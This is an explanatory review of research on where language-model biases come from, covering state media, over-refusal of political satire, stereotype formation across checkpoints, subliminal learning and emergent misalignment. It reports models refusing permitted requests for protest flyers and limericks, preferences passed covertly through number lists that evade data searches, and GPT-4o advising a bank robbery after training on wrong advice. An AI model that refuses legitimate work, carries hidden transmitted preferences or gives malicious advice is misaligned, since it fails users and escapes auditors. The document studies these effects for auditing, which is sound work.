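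For Chinese models, the law is another possible cause, because China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes restrictions required by a government from biases inherited from training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro's use of official slogans in English might therefore come from post-training designed to comply with the rules or from a large amount of official text in its corpus, and its answers alone can't show which.

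Post-training could also affect American models differently in each language. Companies probably do more of it in English, so answers in other languages may be less balanced. If this were the whole explanation, though, we would expect gaps on many subjects and in many languages. GPT-3.5 showed no gap on questions unrelated to China, and there was little gap in the languages of countries with free media. Outsiders still can't rule out that a company trained its model specifically on Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics.

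Translating a question can also change its meaning. In Chinese official usage, "democracy" includes the Communist Party's system of "people's democracy", so asking in Chinese whether China is democratic may be a slightly different question. A model may also assume that someone who writes in Chinese lives in China and adjust its answer to suit them, as models do for conservative and progressive users.

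*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares how DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered 1,200 questions in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan). Changing the script barely changes a question's meaning, so translation is unlikely to explain a gap between the two scripts. But the script also suggests where the asker lives, and the model may adjust its answers to suit. A researcher could test this by asking in English as a resident of Beijing and in Chinese as a resident of Toronto. If the answers followed the stated city rather than the language, the model would be accommodating the asker.

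Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the *Nature* paper's claim that state control of the media "is currently influencing the responses" of commercial models. The claim is probably right, because state media explains more of the evidence than any of the other explanations, though each of them can account for part of it. State media's share of the gap is unknown and could be well under half.

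### Refusals to criticise autocrats

A test of ten models in English seems to point in a different direction. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump.

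The Board's finding that models protect Xi in English is compatible with Waight and colleagues' finding that models are more critical of China's government in English than in Chinese. Waight and colleagues compared two languages for the same country, while the Board compared countries in one language. A model can describe Xi more harshly in English than in Chinese and still refuse to make a flyer in either. The two studies also measured different things, and the replication by Waight and colleagues excludes refusals. When the models the Board tested did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because it could be dangerous.

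The Board says it can't determine the cause. State media in the training data is an unlikely cause, because Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests for flyers about Xi. Two models from the same company probably learned from much the same web pages, so post-training is a better guess. Some models cited laws against insulting a monarch, but the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable.

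The wording of the request may also have contributed. The Board sent its requests from Australia to test whether restrictive laws affect users elsewhere. But the flyer prompt, unlike the limerick prompt, suggested that the user was in the country concerned and could face arrest, because it began "There is a protest in" and then named the country. If the models refused flyers much more often than limericks for restrictive countries, the apparent risk to the user would be a plausible reason.

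### What an open corpus makes possible

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork if a developer publishes its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. The institute's OLMoTrace tool, released in 2025, finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens within seconds because the institute indexed the data in advance, sorting every position by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough to find a passage among four trillion tokens.

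An open corpus could also show how well the half-phrase test works. Suppose an open model completes 8% of the phrases that are in its corpus and 1% of similar phrases that aren't. If a closed model completes 5%, the share of phrases it saw in training would be about

(0.05 − 0.01)/(0.08 − 0.01) = 57%

This assumes that the two models memorise equally well, which may be wrong because larger models usually memorise more. It still shows that a completion rate can be low despite a lot of exposure.

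A matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. Thousands of documents may contain the same phrase, and a model can pick up an article's outlook without repeating its words. Influence estimates try to measure the effect itself. They approximate how much the log-probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ gₐᵀH⁻¹g_d

Here g_d is the direction in which the document pushes the model's weights, and gₐ is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The matrix H reflects how much each change to the weights would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. In a toy model with two weights, where H makes no difference, let gₐ be (0.6, 0.2). A document that pushes the weights by (0.5, −0.1) scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28, so it makes the answer more probable. One that pushes them by (−0.4, 0.1) scores −0.22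 and makes it less probable.

H is far too large to calculate exactly for real models, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, a team at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion weights and found that the influence on an answer was usually spread over many passages. Searching for a single document behind a model's political opinion is therefore likely to fail. Estimates of the combined effect of millions of documents may also be wrong, because the formula assumes a small change to the data.

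The most direct test would be for a developer to train a second copy of the model from scratch without the documents that match state media, then give both copies the same post-training. If the Chinese answer was more favourable in 75% of comparisons for the first copy and 60% for the second, the removed documents would account for 15 of the 25 percentage points above chance. Paraphrases of state media would remain in the corpus, so the true contribution of state media could be larger. Training a large commercial model takes months and costs millions of dollars, so Waight and colleagues added documents to the training data of a small one instead.

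## Telling which stage of training produced a pattern

Retraining a commercial model to find the source of a pattern is expensive, but researchers can learn a lot from models that already exist. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A researcher can give every checkpoint the same test to see when a pattern appears. Other developers publish sets of models that differ in one ingredient, such as the corpus or the random seed (a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training documents). If changing one ingredient changes the pattern more than changing the seed does, that ingredient probably helped cause it.

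### When stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints of small open models. They used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, both of which compare the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The table shows how often OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, favoured the stereotype on CrowS-Pairs. A step is one update of the weights.

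| Point in training | All 1,677 pairs | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the overall rise came in the first 0.5% of pretraining, and 88% in the first 6.8%. The model was learning basic English over the same period.

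The starting score matters in the religion column, where training raised the score from 21% to 44%. Someone who saw only the final score might infer a mild preference against stereotypes and miss the 23-point rise. The untrained model knew nothing about religion, so its low score is probably an artefact of the scoring, which divides each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes (roughly, characters). An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so this method favours whichever sentence has longer tokens. Some of the rise may just be this artefact fading during training.

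The choice of test also affects when a bias seems to appear. Early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer to the multiple-choice questions in BBQ. The two smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular answer letters even after post-training, which can pull the bias score towards zero. Because the ability to take the test appears late in training, someone who used only BBQ might wrongly conclude that bias does too.

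Post-training shifted some scores. Between the last checkpoint before post-training and the finished model, the race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3% and the nationality score rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, so the overall score hardly changed.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal activity of models from three families. They added noise to the word for the group in each sentence, such as "Italy", to disrupt the preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the original activity one place in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. The same places mattered before and after post-training. Activity copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity.

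### Words that occur together

Yahia and colleagues suspected that models pick up stereotypes by learning which words occur together. They tested this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(u, v) = log₂[P(u, v)/(P(u)P(v))]

One StereoSet item offers "soft" or "determined" to describe girls. In an invented corpus of a million short passages, "girls" occurs in 1,000 and "soft" in 2,000, so if the words were unrelated they would share about two passages (1,000 × 2,000/1,000,000). If they share 16, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(16/2) = 3. "Determined" also occurs in 2,000 passages but shares four with "girls", so its PMI with "girls" is log₂(4/2) = 1. The difference, 2, measures how strongly this corpus favours the stereotype.

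The researchers calculated this difference for each test item from a sample of the model's own pretraining data, counting words that occurred within 40 words of each other. They then correlated it with the model's preferences, adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From training step 2,000 on, the correlation was significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both tests. This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from their corpora, because it connects particular word pairs with particular preferences. The method can't identify which corpus a model learned from, since most large English corpora probably contain many of the same associations.

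### Differences between seeds and between corpora

Ten versions of Pythia 410M were trained on the same documents and differ only in their random seeds. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. A gap that large between two commercial models might therefore not come from a difference in their training data.

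The 19-point spread largely reflects the size of the test, because only 72 pairs concern physical appearance. If ten models decided every pair by tossing a coin that lands on the stereotype 57% of the time, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.57 × 0.43/72) = 5.8 points and would typically spread over about 18 points. The real figures were 5.9 and 19. So a new seed changed the models' preferences on these sentences, but that doesn't show that it changed a general attitude to people's appearance.

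Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differ only in their data recipe, the sources and filters used to build the corpus. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 56.2% to 55.3% but raised the score for physical appearance. Removing a source to reduce one bias could therefore increase another.

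Chance could explain many of these changes, because the comparison included only one model for each recipe. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across recipes and 1.2 across seeds. This suggests that chance could account for nearly half of the variance between recipes, though the estimate is rough because the seeds came from a smaller model. Removing any of the tested sources (code, mathematics, Reddit or FLAN) from that corpus raised the score for physical appearance. It seems more likely that the one model trained on the full corpus happened to score low than that all these sources had been reducing the bias. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, researchers would need about six seeds per recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

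### Political content in the training data

Political opinions are harder to trace than word associations, because two documents can use the same words to argue opposite things. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had two language models classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of the two breaking ties. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, and excluded the code and mathematics parts of the pretraining corpora.

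| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left/right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

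The post-training data contained less political material than the pretraining data, but its political material leaned further left. The exact ratios are uncertain. On human-labelled news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may underestimate the lean. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. This rate must be lower on web pages, since the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political, but even a low rate can produce many false positives when most documents are neutral. A separate count of news outlets with known leanings also found more left-leaning material in three of the pretraining datasets.

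Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy positions, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. They calculated a dataset's stance on each position as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents that support and oppose it. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and instructions to collect 2,160 answers per statement. The correlation between the models' stances and the datasets' stances averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs. It was 0.92 for OLMo 3 after pretraining and Dolma 3, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, though the latter wasn't statistically significant.

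These correlations are weak evidence that a model got its opinions from its own corpus. Four of the positions are broadly left-wing and four broadly right-wing, so any left-leaning model will correlate with any left-leaning dataset. The pretraining datasets also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average. If OLMo 3's stances correlate at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3's correlate at 0.96 with another corpus, then OLMo 3's must correlate with that corpus at 0.77 or more, even if the model never saw it. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't establish causation.

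After pretraining alone, OLMo 3's answers leaned the same way on each issue as the finished model's, but less strongly. In this model, at least, the political lean seems to begin in pretraining, and post-training strengthens it.

### Exchanging the post-training data

Checkpoints show when a pattern appears, but not whether different post-training data would have produced a different one. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with a method they call cross-tuning. They trained copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on either the model's own collection of instructions and answers or the other model's. They used three seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models.

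They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have found in people. For example, a model decides what percentage of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and one version of the question first asks whether it will be more than 74%. If the model chooses a higher percentage in that version than in the one without the number, the number has biased its decision. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1.

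The researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretraining and 1.33 between models with different pretraining. It was 1.24 between models with the same instruction data and 1.28 between models with different instruction data, so sharing pretraining made models more alike than sharing instruction data did. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But even models with the same pretraining differed a lot. "Pretraining" here also covers every difference between the two models before instruction tuning, including size and design, so we can't attribute the effect to the corpus alone.

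Itzhak and colleagues conclude that post-training makes only minor adjustments. Their own scores for three of the biases complicate this:

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, post-trained | T5, pretrained | T5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

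(The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.) Most of these biases appeared only after post-training. Their direction seems to depend on pretraining, because most cross-tuned models kept the direction of their pretrained model on the two biases where OLMo and T5 went opposite ways. Pretraining may create a tendency that post-training brings out. But the pretrained models may have scored near zero because they couldn't follow the questions, as happened with BBQ.

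### Why hiring decisions may have changed

Gao and colleagues found in their hiring audits that the racial gap reversed direction between model generations, and they suspected that post-training was responsible. The reversal is surprising if post-training hardly changes stereotypes.

Both findings could be right, because the tests measure different probabilities. CrowS-Pairs uses the probability of a sentence as ordinary text, while a hiring audit depends on the probability of "yes" in reply to a request. Post-training works mainly on replies to requests, so it could change a model's decisions and leave its sentence probabilities almost unchanged. The large shifts in the cognitive biases fit this explanation, but they come from different models and different decisions. The reversal could also have other causes. Companies changed their pretraining data between 2023 and 2026, Yahia and colleagues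 tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and commercial post-training may have stronger effects than the open methods they studied.

To find out, researchers could take an open model with checkpoints from every stage, such as OLMo 3, and give each checkpoint both the hiring audit and CrowS-Pairs.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hiring gap changes in post-training but the sentence scores don't | Post-training changes decisions and leaves associations alone |
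| The hiring gap is the same before and after post-training | The gap comes from pretraining |
| The hiring gap and the sentence scores change together | Post-training changes the associations too |

The audit should use the same plain-text prompt at every stage, because a change of format could change the answers. It should also include clearly qualified and clearly unqualified candidates. If a checkpoint can't tell them apart, the absence of a racial gap isn't evidence that it is unbiased. Cross-tuning with several seeds would then show whether the same post-training data produces the gap in different pretrained models.

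Researchers should compare the two stages using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Post-training can make a model more likely to accept every candidate, which can change the gap in percentage points even if a name's effect on the log-odds stays the same. Suppose a White name adds 0.3 to the log-odds at both stages, relative to a Black name. If the pretrained model accepts 50% of Black-named candidates, the gap is 7.4 percentage points. If the post-trained model accepts 95% of them, the gap is only 1.2 points.

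### Preferences learned from lists of numbers

All these methods assume that a model's behaviour resembles its training data in some way. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an exception, which they called subliminal learning. A model with a particular preference writes text unrelated to that preference, and a second model trained on the text acquires the preference anyway.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B and another open model. They gave one copy of each model, the teacher, background instructions to love an animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything besides these numbers and trained another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instructions. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers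 to questions about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% at the most effective training setting.

The preference appeared when the student was tested with its training background instructions, which said only that it was Qwen, a helpful assistant. When the researchers removed those instructions, the rate was 12.9%. An auditor who tested the model under only one set of instructions might miss the preference.

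Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Changing the teacher's weights to make it love wolves also slightly changes which numbers it prefers. When the student learns to produce those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it picks up some of the love of wolves as well. This suggested that the effect might need identical starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it doesn't, although it is much weaker without them. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unaltered model's numbers. These are the results for small Pythia models:

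| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students of the same model still acquired 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

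Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of new weights and training only those, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues still found it in a Pythia model after training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Their models are small and the preferences trivial, and some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student's general use of language got worse. These results therefore don't show that political views would pass between commercial models as easily.

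A preference may also show up in a model's probabilities but not in its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes student models whose teacher models hated owls. The students never named the owl as their favourite animal, yet they gave it a higher log-probability than the original model did. A researcher who checked only the answers would have thought the training had no effect, and the higher log-probability by itself could have suggested that the teacher liked owls.

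### Bad advice and general misbehaviour

A behaviour can also come from training examples that only loosely resemble it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects had the same effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this, so the effect came from the errors rather than the additional training itself. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless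 examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour.

The researchers looked for internal features that became more active after the harmful training. Strengthening one, which they interpreted as a "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. They found these features with a tool built from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. This suggests that the model learned about malicious characters in pretraining, and that training on wrong advice made it act like one.

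If so, there is no good way to say what share of the misbehaviour came from each stage. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are malicious when it has learned about malicious characters and then trains on bad advice, and none are if either is missing (invented figures). Removing either one prevents all the misbehaviour, so each is responsible for the full 40 points, and the two shares add up to 200%.

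Individual examples also differ in importance. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence on this behaviour, removed some of the examples and trained the model again:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
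|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

A separate program that rates texts for harmfulness was worse at finding the influential examples. The most influential examples also differed between models, so the same document can affect one model much more than another.

### Inferring the data from the answers

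If a pattern in a model's answers is common in ordinary writing and appears across random seeds and model families, it is reasonable evidence that the training data contained similar content. Many stereotypes meet this standard. A pattern found in only one model is much weaker evidence, because it could come from the random seed, from training on numbers generated by another model, or from training on bad advice about a different subject.

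Searching the training data has a similar limit. A search for wolves in the student's number lists would find nothing, and so would a search for bank robbery in the advice about cars. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't rule out a dataset as the cause of a tendency.

An auditor should also ask which model wrote any machine-generated text in the training data, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. An older model with the same tendency could be the source, even if its text never mentions the subject. Testing the older model isn't enough to rule it out as the source. Tang and colleagues found that older models used as teachers could have similar preference scores but pass on very different amounts of the preference, depending on how the documents used to train it into them were written. The more reliable check is to train a second version of the new model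 without the suspect text, using several random seeds for each version.
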